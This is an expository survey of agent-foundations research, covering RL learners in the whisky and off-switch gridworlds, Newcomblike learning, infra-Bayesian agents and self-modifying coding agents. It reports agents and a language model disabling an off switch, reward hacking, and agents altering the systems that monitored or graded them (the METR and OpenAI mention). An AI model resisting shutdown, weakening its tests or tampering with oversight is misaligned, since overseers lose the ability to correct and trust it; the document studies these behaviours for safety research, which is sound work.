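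Many learning methods find the same optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, even though their objectives differ. Langlois and Everitt compared four. Three of them keep a table of values and, after each step, move the entry for the executed action part of the way towards $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$. They differ only in the next action, $a'$, used in this update. Q-learning uses the action with the highest entry. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the virtual policy, whether or not the agent goes on to perform it. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that actually occurs. The fourth, *evolution strategies*, has no table. It tries random variations of the whole policy and moves the policy towards those that get more reward.

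Langlois and Everitt prove that if the first two methods keep trying every action in every state, and Virtual Sarsa's random exploration fades away, their tables converge to the values of a world in which nothing interferes with the actions. On the robot with the worn motor, Q-learning's value for a full battery therefore approaches 8.47, although the robot never averages more than 7.76. Empirical Sarsa converges to 7.76. If the owner offered a single reward of 8 to stop for good, a robot using Q-learning would decline, even though continuing would earn it at most 7.76 on average.

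### Whisky and an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small grids in which something interferes with the agent's actions. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the gold, loses 1 per step, and gets 5 for drinking a flask of whisky that stands in the way. After it drinks, 90% of its actions are random. In the second, the path to the goal crosses a cell that acts as an off switch, with a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the end of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the switch. The intended behaviour is to leave both the whisky and the button alone.

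They found that Sarsa took the interference into account and Q-learning ignored it. They attributed this to Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about the best policy whichever policy it follows, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns about the policy it is following.

In 2021, Langlois and Everitt tested this explanation by running all four methods on both grids, with 15 runs each of $10^8$ steps. They shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two and biased the drunken steps away from the gold, because random steps would barely hinder the agent in such a small space.

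| Method | Assumed next action | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one in its table | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from its chosen policy | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one that occurs | no | yes |
| Evolution strategies | none | no | yes |

Virtual Sarsa drinks even though it is on-policy, so the 2017 explanation was wrong. The behaviour depends on whether the update uses the actions that the agent actually performed. Virtual Sarsa's runs on the off-switch grid sometimes flipped between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a learning rate that never decreased.

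Q-learning leads the agent to drink the whisky because it values each drunken state by its best entry, as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Ignoring discounting, drinking therefore looks better than the detour by 7, with 5 for the flask and 2 for the steps saved. When the drunken agent staggers left, the update lowers the entry for "left" but leaves the entry for "right" unchanged, so the overestimate remains. In the off-switch grid, the same overestimate makes the button look like a pointless detour. Leike and colleagues had seen a hint of this when Rainbow, their off-policy learner, quickly learned to avoid the whisky with updates that covered three steps instead of one. This worked because each update then included two later actions the agent had actually taken.

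None of the four methods behaved well in both grids. The model represents a drunken stagger and a legitimate shutdown as the same kind of event, and each method either takes such events into account or ignores them. The ignorant agent's indifference to self-modification was therefore useful when the event was a shutdown but dangerous when it was a drunken stagger.

A designer can get both behaviours out of Q-learning by changing what the log records. If the log for the whisky grid records the action the agent chose rather than the one executed, Q-learning treats the staggering as part of how the environment responds and learns to avoid the flask. For the off switch, the log should keep recording the executed action, so the designer has to know beforehand which interference is damage and which is correction.

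Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference with later actions but not with the present one. Langlois and Everitt tested learners with three buttons, worth rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a device that mostly pressed whichever buttons the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the button worth 1 but averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to choose mainly the button worth −1 and averaged 0.55.

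Sometimes no policy is best by its own estimates, so empirical Sarsa has nothing to converge to. In another example, the first button is worth 2 and the second −2, while the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. But if the policy picks the third button with probability 1, the device presses the second instead. As long as the probability is below 1, the third button is the best choice, so the agent should choose it more often. Once the probability reaches 1, the first button is better.

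### Language models in the same grids

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested two language models on text versions of the grids. Each model plans a whole route, sees the reward, and after three attempts rewrites its own instructions for the next round. The description of the whisky grid includes an item worth 5 but no information about random actions.

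Without the rewriting step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both mistakes, drinking the whisky and pressing the button. When it could reflect on its rewards, it learned within one round to walk round the flask, but it kept pressing the button. Empirical Sarsa behaves the same way, and for the same reason, since pressing the button earns more on average. Claude stopped pressing it only when Gallego added a warning after each dangerous step. The warnings came from a program already written to identify those steps, so here too somebody had to specify what was dangerous for the learner. Gemini 3 Flash also learned to avoid the whisky, but its off-switch results varied too much across three seeds to support a conclusion.

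Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models without telling them the goal. All four scored close to the estimated maximum in the whisky grid, but this doesn't show that they avoided the whisky, because an agent that drinks it and gets lucky earns more than one that goes round it. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell, marked "I", for something to collect. When the cell shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

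Leike and colleagues offered their grids as "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that misbehaves in a grid is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment. The Qwen result shows why passing the check is much less informative than failing it. Grids are more useful for isolating causes. The two kinds of Sarsa differ in only one term of one formula, so little else could explain why one drinks and the other doesn't. But the results don't show how often a deployed system will encounter anything like the flask.

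A mismatch of this kind is already common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. One program generates the text quickly and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights, but their arithmetic differs slightly, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). The policy that acts therefore differs slightly from the one the updates assume. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing an ordinary setup with one in which the two programs agree exactly. In the ordinary setup, a 30-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate after step 280, and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With exact agreement, the reward reached 0.534.

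One remedy is to weight each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the generating program gave it 0.25, the weight is 0.8. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this weighting corrects for the mismatch in how each token is chosen, but not in how often the text before it comes up.

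### Learning in a world that responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues study learners in *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are MDPs whose transitions and rewards depend on the agent's policy. Their learners are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

Let $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ be the true expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take is the best one given that policy:

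$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_\pi(a\mid s)=\max_b q_\pi(b\mid s)$$

The word comes from philosophy, where some decision theorists hold that a rational decision is one that still looks best after the agent has made it. Aumann and colleagues apply much the same test to the absent-minded driver's plan.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy is ratifiable. If some other action were better under that policy, a learner that kept exploring would eventually estimate that action's value as higher and move away from the policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the world's response varies continuously with the policy. A predictor that estimates the policy by sampling from it meets this condition.

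Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor of this kind. The learner one-boxes with probability $p$. The predictor runs a copy of the policy once, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. The learner then makes its own random choice. The two actions are worth

$$q(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad q(\text{two boxes})=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every $p$, so it is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that starts at $p=0.9$ averages $900,100. As it learns, it shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with $1,000. It never learns that a different policy would have earned it $1,000,000, because its table only contains the values of actions under the current policy.

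If the predictor could foresee the learner's actual choice with 75% accuracy, random element included, one-boxing would earn the learner more on average, and it would learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent this version. The same algorithm behaves like an evidential agent when the prediction tracks its action and like a causal agent when the prediction tracks its policy. A learner may also stay with one-boxing if it stops exploring before it has tried two-boxing enough.

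Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death samples a city from the traveller's policy and goes there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with probability one half. But a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't randomise evenly. Whenever it has chosen one city for a while, the other starts to look safer and it switches.

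A *softmax* learner, which raises an action's probability smoothly as its estimate rises, can find such a mixture. In a version of the problem where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, it reliably found that policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions where softmax fails. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the three, and whenever the learner's policy comes near that mixture, further learning moves it away. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

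Since 2023, researchers have studied the same difficulty in more applied work, under the name *performative reinforcement learning*. The central idea is a *performatively stable* policy, which remains optimal in the MDP it brings about. This is close to being ratifiable. The usual method is to deploy a policy, retrain on the world that results, and repeat. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is sure to work only if the world doesn't respond too sharply to the policy. The paper finds that a mixture of the policies an algorithm produces during training can reach a local form of stability without that assumption.

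However, a stable policy can still do badly, and two-boxing is an example. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the earlier algorithms for pursuing stable policies that may be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that finds the best policy instead. In the self-driving example, the best policy would take into account how other drivers treat a car they know to be careful.

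### Environments that run a copy of the agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem only needs to know what the agent does in the current situation. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) lets the environment compute what the agent would do after an entirely different history. These *extended environments* contain a copy of the agent, which they can train and query separately.

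In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns. The agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs the copy to see what it would do if there were a button, and the agent gets 1 if the copy would leave it alone and −1 if the copy would push it. An agent that never pushes averages 0.5 per turn, and one that always pushes averages −0.5.

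Four standard algorithms each played 100,000 turns. Q-learning averaged −0.45, and the deep-learning methods DQN, A2C and PPO averaged −0.47, −0.50 and −0.24. As in Newcomb's problem, pushing is always better when the button is there, and on a turn without a button the agent experiences nothing that connects the penalty with its habit of pushing.

Alexander and colleagues also tried a simple change to the agents, the *reality check*. Before acting, the agent checks that it would have taken each action in its history. If it finds one it wouldn't have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. They prove that this makes no difference in an ordinary environment, because a real history never fails the check. An ordinary environment never shows what a program would do after a history its policy can't produce, but an extended environment can feed such histories to the copy.

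Average scores on 25 extended environments, each also run with its rewards reversed, went up for all four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

One of the environments shows how the check can help. It rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. Eventually the zero-reward history contains an action that the copy wouldn't have taken, and the copy freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the agent for repeating its first action, which any of these algorithms can learn.

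Alexander and colleagues propose such scores as a measure of self-reflection, but the current library of environments doesn't seem to measure it well. A rule that takes the first action it has never seen punished scored 0.76, more than any of the learning algorithms, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to the library's lack of sophistication. The reality check also raises the scores without the agent learning anything about itself, because it makes the copy easier to predict.

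### Planning for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, tries to deal with worlds that respond to the policy and also with worlds too complicated for the agent to have a grain of truth. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these open. It might hold that a button pays off between 30% and 70% of the time and that anything in this range is possible, without saying how likely each value is. Uncertainty without probabilities is called *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent deals with it by choosing the policy whose worst case is best:

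$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\,\in\,\Psi(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

Here $f$ scores whole histories, and $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set of possibilities the agent allows for if it follows $\pi$. Each possibility is an *a-measure*, which consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. At the start, $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

The offset $b$ keeps the agent sticking to its original plan. Suppose a coin is tossed. Heads pays 10 and ends the game, while tails lets the agent choose among options worth at most 8. The agent considers two possibilities, a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of heads. The coin lands tails. A Bayesian would discard the heads branch, but the infra-Bayesian agent stores its value in $b$. If the agent's choice is now worth $x$, the first possibility scores $9+0.1x$ and the second $1+0.9x$. The second is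 always lower, so the agent plans for that one alone, as it would have before the toss. Without the offsets, it would have to guard against both possibilities and might abandon its original plan.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, presents the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple one-state problems. Without Knightian uncertainty, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one. In the first real test, a slot machine has two arms. The first pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability may change at any moment. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent might pull either arm, depending on its prior, though with a uniform prior it would also pull the second.

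The next test is a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the opaque one. The agent chooses optimally, one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below. It does far better than the learners of Bell and colleagues, but the comparison is uneven because the experimenters gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any planner that scored whole policies with the same correct model would have made the same choice, with or without Knightian uncertainty.

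The third test does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward 70% of the time and which does so 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a definite probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. The table gives the median regret, which is the expected reward an agent lost by not following the best policy.

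| Chance of a risky world | Bayesian agent's estimate | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With a badly wrong estimate, the Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm because it saw no sign of danger until the first catastrophe. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a good estimate, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and much better in safe ones. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave the higher reward but avoided it, because that arm would have been the trap in a risky world. Its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, each adding 0.4.

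## AI systems observed changing themselves

The policy of a present-day language-model agent is harder to identify than that of these small learners, whose designers could point to the rule that was the policy. The agent has a language model, whose weights (billions of learned numbers) determine the probability of each next token. It also has an ordinary program around the model, called the *harness* or scaffold, which assembles the model's prompt, runs the tools the model calls and keeps files from one session to the next.

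### Four things one could call the policy

The policy could be the weights alone, the weights and the prompt, those two plus the memory files and tools, or all of these plus the process that retrains the weights.

Suppose a coding agent has an instruction file, which the harness copies into the prompt at the start of every session. After submitting broken code, the agent adds an instruction to the file to run the tests before submitting. It then runs the tests in 90% of sessions, up from 20% before the edit.

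If the policy is the weights, the edit hasn't changed it. The weights always gave a 20% chance of running the tests after a prompt without the line and a 90% chance after a prompt with it. The edit is an action that affects what the agent later reads. But if the policy is the weights together with the prompt, the agent has replaced a policy that usually skips the tests with one that usually runs them. This is policy self-modification, as when Everitt and colleagues' agent names the policy that will choose its next action.

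| What counts as the policy | Agent edits its instruction file | Agent rewrites a tool | Developer retrains the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ordinary history | change in the environment | new policy |
| Weights and prompt | new policy | change in the environment | new policy |
| Weights, prompt, files and tools | new policy | new policy | new policy |
| All of these and the retraining process | ordinary history | ordinary history | ordinary history |

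The last row follows because a learning algorithm is a fixed policy over histories. As with Cursor Tab, this is true only if "the agent" includes everything that determines when and how the weights change.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that rules for AI self-improvement often depend on whether anyone has retrained the model. It argues that auditors should also track the harness, the software around the model, because an agent can change its behaviour by rewriting that software while its weights stay frozen.

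### Agents that rewrite their harness

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether the model, the harness, the environment or the improving procedure changes. Changing the harness requires no training.

The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It makes a change and tests the result, without the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

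After 80 rounds, the best agents could replace a single string in a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and pick the best. On one benchmark, two of the steps that led to the best agent had lowered the score. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would never install a worse successor, but the model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always built on the latest working agent. It did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

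In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handwritten procedure turns the logs into a proposed change, and the agent can't edit that procedure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure editable too, while keeping the model and the evaluation fixed. Their system improved about as much as its predecessor at coding, and more at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a persistent memory and a record of past performance to its own procedure, and these helped when the experimenters applied the procedure to a new field, grading mathematical solutions.

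In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents better evidence for each edit. An agent can compare its own failures on several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. The score on one 60-task benchmark rose by ten percentage points, but that is only six tasks, and the search had used those same tasks. Results on new benchmarks are better evidence. A harness evolved on short programming exercises raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs to large codebases, from 16.7% to 26.7%. A harness evolved by an earlier method lowered it to 13.3%.

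The scoring can change as well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents evolve alongside the AI reviewers that grade their work. A new reviewer takes over only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then discards every score that depended on the old reviewer. A program that can edit its own tests might weaken them, and the fixed examples partly guard against this because the program cannot change them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which the system AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

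These systems all finish an edit before testing the new agent. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead rewrites its tools while running. If the tools are part of the policy, the policy can change in the middle of a history. Leike's product formula then no longer applies, because it has the same $\pi$ in every factor.

### Models that change their weights

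*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a *self-edit* as any executable procedure by which a system intends to change itself to do better at a task. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower kind, in which a model writes its own training data and sometimes chooses the training settings. An ordinary training program then updates the weights. In one task, the model reads a passage, writes out its implications, is trained on them, and answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to better answers.

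The reward for a self-edit depends on the weights it is applied to, since the same training data may help one version of the model but not another. Zweiger and colleagues therefore say the state must be the pair $(C,\theta)$, where $C$ is the passage and $\theta$ the current weights, although the model sees only $C$. The MDP formalism still works, but only if the policy's own parameters are treated as part of its environment's hidden state. Experience gathered with old weights also goes out of date, so the researchers collected new experience with the current model.

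In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training program and gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems and a copy of its weights, which it could edit by writing code. A common failure was that the model repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The model could compare the edited copy with the original on practice problems, then submit or withdraw the edit. It withdrew five times in the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems.

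Smaller models did badly with the same tools. One with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests and then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

| System | What may change | What stays fixed | How a change is accepted | Scores before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | harness | model, archive rules, choice of parents | the new agent runs and can still edit code | SWE-bench: 20.0%, 50.0%; Polyglot: 14.2%, 30.7% |
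| Mendel Gödel Machine | harness | model, search procedure | the archive keeps every version, and the search picks the one with the best test record | SWE-bench: 68.3%, 78.3%; Polyglot: 50.8%, 93.3% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | harness and AI reviewers | model, examples with known answers, scoring program | tests and the current reviewer guide the search; a new reviewer must beat the old one on the fixed examples | DeepSWE: 68.8%, 82.1% |
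| Self-adapting language models | weights, through self-written training data | training method, test questions | training reinforces self-edits that improve answers | passages: 32.7%, 47.0%; puzzles: 0%, 72.5% |
| Self-rewriting model | most weights, directly | input and output layers | the model submits the edit after testing it | mathematics: 57.2%, 63.8% |

SWE-bench, Polyglot and DeepSWE are coding benchmarks. The systems used different models and tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. The puzzle result, in which 29 of 40 self-edits succeeded, is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from eight puzzles chosen because a small model could solve them with the right training settings.

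### Swapping the model and keeping the harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other models into the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the SWE-bench scores:

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the original harness, the three models' results are close enough that the differences could be noise. With the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves nearly twice as many tasks as o3-mini. Someone who knew only an agent's weights could not have predicted this, so a description used to forecast what a coding agent will do should include its harness.

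The result doesn't refute the view that the weights are the policy, because each set of weights still assigns the same probabilities to the same text. No record of a system changing itself could refute the policy picture as a whole, because one can always define "the agent" broadly enough to make the change part of its history, provided that the history includes everything the change depended on. An experiment can still show that a particular description fails to predict behaviour, or that a part the system's designers treated as fixed can change.

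These experiments also show little about how an agent values its own modification. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent receives the new feature as a coding task, and an outside program selects which descendants to develop further. The self-rewriting model decides whether to submit its edit, but its instructions call for an edit only if one clearly helps, so it may just be following instructions when it withdraws one. It also edits a copy and starts every session from the original weights, so small errors cannot compound over a chain of successors. Zweiger and colleagues did test a chain of edits, and found that their model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones.

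The fixed parts of these systems stay fixed only because the experimenters keep them out of the agent's reach, usually with a sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, and OpenAI's disclosures of October 2026 describe agents that interfered with systems beyond their assigned tasks. In some cases, the agents altered the systems that ran, monitored or graded them.

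### A theory of agents that edit their harness

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when it is safe to adopt such an edit. Their agent at step $k$ is a pair $A_k=(M,C_k)$, where the model $M$ never changes and the harness $C_k$ can. Together they form a *Markov kernel*, a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each task $t$:

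$$o\sim A_k(\cdot\mid t)$$

This is a policy with tasks in place of states. Some tasks come from users. In others, the agent is given a record of its failures and has to propose a change $c$ to the harness. If the change passes a validation rule, the next agent is $A_{k+1}=A_k\oplus c$, meaning $A_k$ with the change applied. The same kernel therefore handles users' tasks and generates its own modifications.

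An edit can improve one of these functions and ruin the other. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first update raises the expected reward by 1/4, after which the agent generates only changes that make no difference. Tests on users' tasks would show only the improvement. Wang and colleagues, who raised a similar worry about human correction, want safety checks to cover the learner an agent becomes, including what it can represent, how it updates, which edits it accepts, what it remembers and what it treats as reward.

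The central result of Cai and colleagues concerns edits that fix some failures but may break things that used to work. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of previously failed tasks to the change in average reward, and $\delta$ a limit on the average change, up or down, on tasks that used to succeed. Then

$$\text{gain}\;\ge\;L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

For example, suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and an edit fixes a fifth of the failures, so $L$ is 0.06. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the average reward rises by at least 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the edit might lower it. The validation rule estimates these quantities on sample tasks and approves the edit only if the gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error.

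This caution limits how far the agent can improve. An agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks could gain at most 4 percentage points, but with $\delta$ at 0.05 the rule has to allow for losses of 4.8 points, so it can't approve any edit. A second rule, which measures how much each edit actually loses, can approve edits past this limit. But smaller gains are harder to distinguish from noise, and Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the amount of testing needed grows without limit as the agent approaches perfection.

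In the experiment on data-science problems, the rule approved only 2 of 288 proposed edits. In retests on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the edits appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. Those figures are very uncertain, but further runs confirmed that at least one rejected edit was a real improvement. A self-modifying agent can therefore stop improving because its tests are too small, even when it is still proposing good edits.

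The main theorems assume that the distribution of users' tasks doesn't depend on the agent, which is the third of the five assumptions applied to a new setting. This is doubtful for a commercial product, because people bring harder work to an agent they hear has improved. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and the agent succeeds on 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 65%. An update raises these rates to 80% and 40%. If users respond by bringing hard tasks half the time, the overall rate falls to 60%, although the agent is better at both kinds.

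Cai and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix by giving each agent its own distribution of tasks. They also subtract $\varrho$, the share of tasks that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one, from the guaranteed gain. For the example agent that fixes a fifth of its failures, a shift of 2.5% of tasks would reduce the guaranteed gain to zero. The relaxed version still assumes that users respond only to the current agent and not to the updates that led to it, so it leaves out users who gave up after an earlier bad version.

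To use the correction, a developer needs an upper limit on $\varrho$ before releasing the update, when nobody has yet seen which tasks users will give the new agent. A small trial may not provide this limit, because users respond partly to an agent's reputation, and a version that few people have tried doesn't have one yet. The test of careful driving made caution look good for the same reason.

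## Whether agent foundations should repair or replace the policy

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether they can build a theory of embedded agents from repairs to the policy model, such as Cai and colleagues' correction for users' responses, or whether they need to stop treating an agent as a policy.

Much of the argument concerns the agenda in *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problem areas and drop at least one of the five assumptions in each.

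| Problem area | What the agent has to do | Assumption given up |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | compare actions when its own choice is a fact about the world | the world responds only to actions; the boundary is given |
| Embedded world-models | model a world that contains the agent and is larger than it | computing the action is free |
| Robust delegation | create or become a more capable successor with the same goals | the rule is fixed |
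| Subsystem alignment | keep its own parts from working against it | the boundary is given, since a part may be an agent too |

The match is rough because Demski and Garrabrant regard the four areas as aspects of one problem. None of the areas is mainly about worn motors, but an agent without well-defined output channels can't be sure that the action it chooses is the one that happens.

Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem belong to decision theory. World-models raise a different difficulty because real agents, unlike Bayesian ones, don't know every consequence of their beliefs. A cleaning robot may have a complete map of the furniture, which determines the shortest route through the house, but not enough time to work out the route. Ordinary probability theory handles this *logical uncertainty* badly. No computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently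 rich mathematical theory, and if an agent starts from a computable one and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant helped develop, is a weaker standard. Roughly, the agent's beliefs only have to withstand bets that someone could work out quickly.

In robust delegation, an agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. Requiring proof that the successor is trustworthy leads to the Löbian obstacle, but trusting it without any grounds leads to the *procrastination paradox*, in which the agent puts off a task forever because its future self can always do it.

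The successor may also pursue an imperfect measure of what the first agent wanted. A *quantilizer* limits the harm from errors in the measure by choosing at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of a trusted set of actions. If the measure overrates actions in the set by 0.001 on average, it overrates the chosen action by at most 0.1 on average, even if all the error falls on the top 1%. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer, so the protection could disappear the first time it modifies itself.

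Subsystem alignment covers agents that appear inside other agents. A search through programs may find one that is itself searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*. Its goal only has to produce good results in the cases the outer search checked. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find a program whose goal is to knead dough.

### Keeping expected utility and policies

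Meulemans and colleagues kept expected utility and widened the agent's beliefs to cover whole universes, including the agent itself. Cole Wyeth, who works on the same family of theories, defends the existing foundations in *We are confused about agency*. The title is a common claim in agent foundations, and Wyeth is about 65% confident that it is wrong. Probability theory, game theory and learning theory already share many concepts, and Wyeth thinks someone who mastered them could explain agency almost as well as evolution and genetics explain life. Wyeth expects agents with limited computation to resemble living things, which share common principles but have many different mechanisms. Expected utility would remain the right theory for ideal agents, but there would be no equally clean theory for agents with limited computation.

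Critics replied in the comments that the failures of expected utility are the kind of anomaly that precedes a new theory, as in physics before Einstein. One critic argued that a theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded ones as the bound loosens. Wyeth agrees that any clean theory would have to do this, but says this doesn't show that such a theory exists. If Wyeth is right, researchers should work on particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how one system can reliably allow another to correct it, without waiting for new foundations.

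Another repair has the agent choose among whole policies, as updateless agents do, and as infra-Bayesian agents do by comparing the policies' worst cases. This handles a world that responds to the policy and stops the agent's later choices from undermining its earlier plans, but it requires more computation. A robot deciding whether to clean or dock has two actions to compare. If it decides beforehand how to respond to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten binary battery readings, it has $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, deterministic rules to compare. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent has to make this choice at the start, when it is least capable, on behalf of a later self that may be much more capable.

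### Wentworth's case for starting with abstraction

John Wentworth thinks that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction, which means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to answer some questions reliably. For example, a street map omits most facts about a city but still lets a driver find a way across it. An agent smaller than its world has to rely on models like this, and Wentworth argues that the other three problem areas depend on them too. The agent needs a simplified causal model that represents its own decision in order to weigh an action. It has to translate its goals from an old model into a better one, which may not contain the same objects, in order to improve itself safely. It also has to recognise which parts of a complicated system are building their own models in order to keep its parts aligned.

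In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly statements, Wentworth still considers abstraction the main bottleneck. His standard example is a gas. Collisions between molecules amplify tiny uncertainties so quickly that soon only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict the gas's motion. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human.

A *natural latent* generalises the example. It is a quantity $\Lambda$ that one can estimate from many different parts of a system, and that accounts for the connections between the parts $x_1,\ldots,x_n$:

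$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid\Lambda)\approx\prod_{i}P(x_i\mid\Lambda)$$

Suppose a party leaves every room in the house dirty. The robot can tell from any one room that there was a party, and once it knows this, seeing the dirt in the hall doesn't help it predict the dirt in the kitchen. "There was a party" is then a natural latent, and robots of quite different designs would have reason to use the concept.

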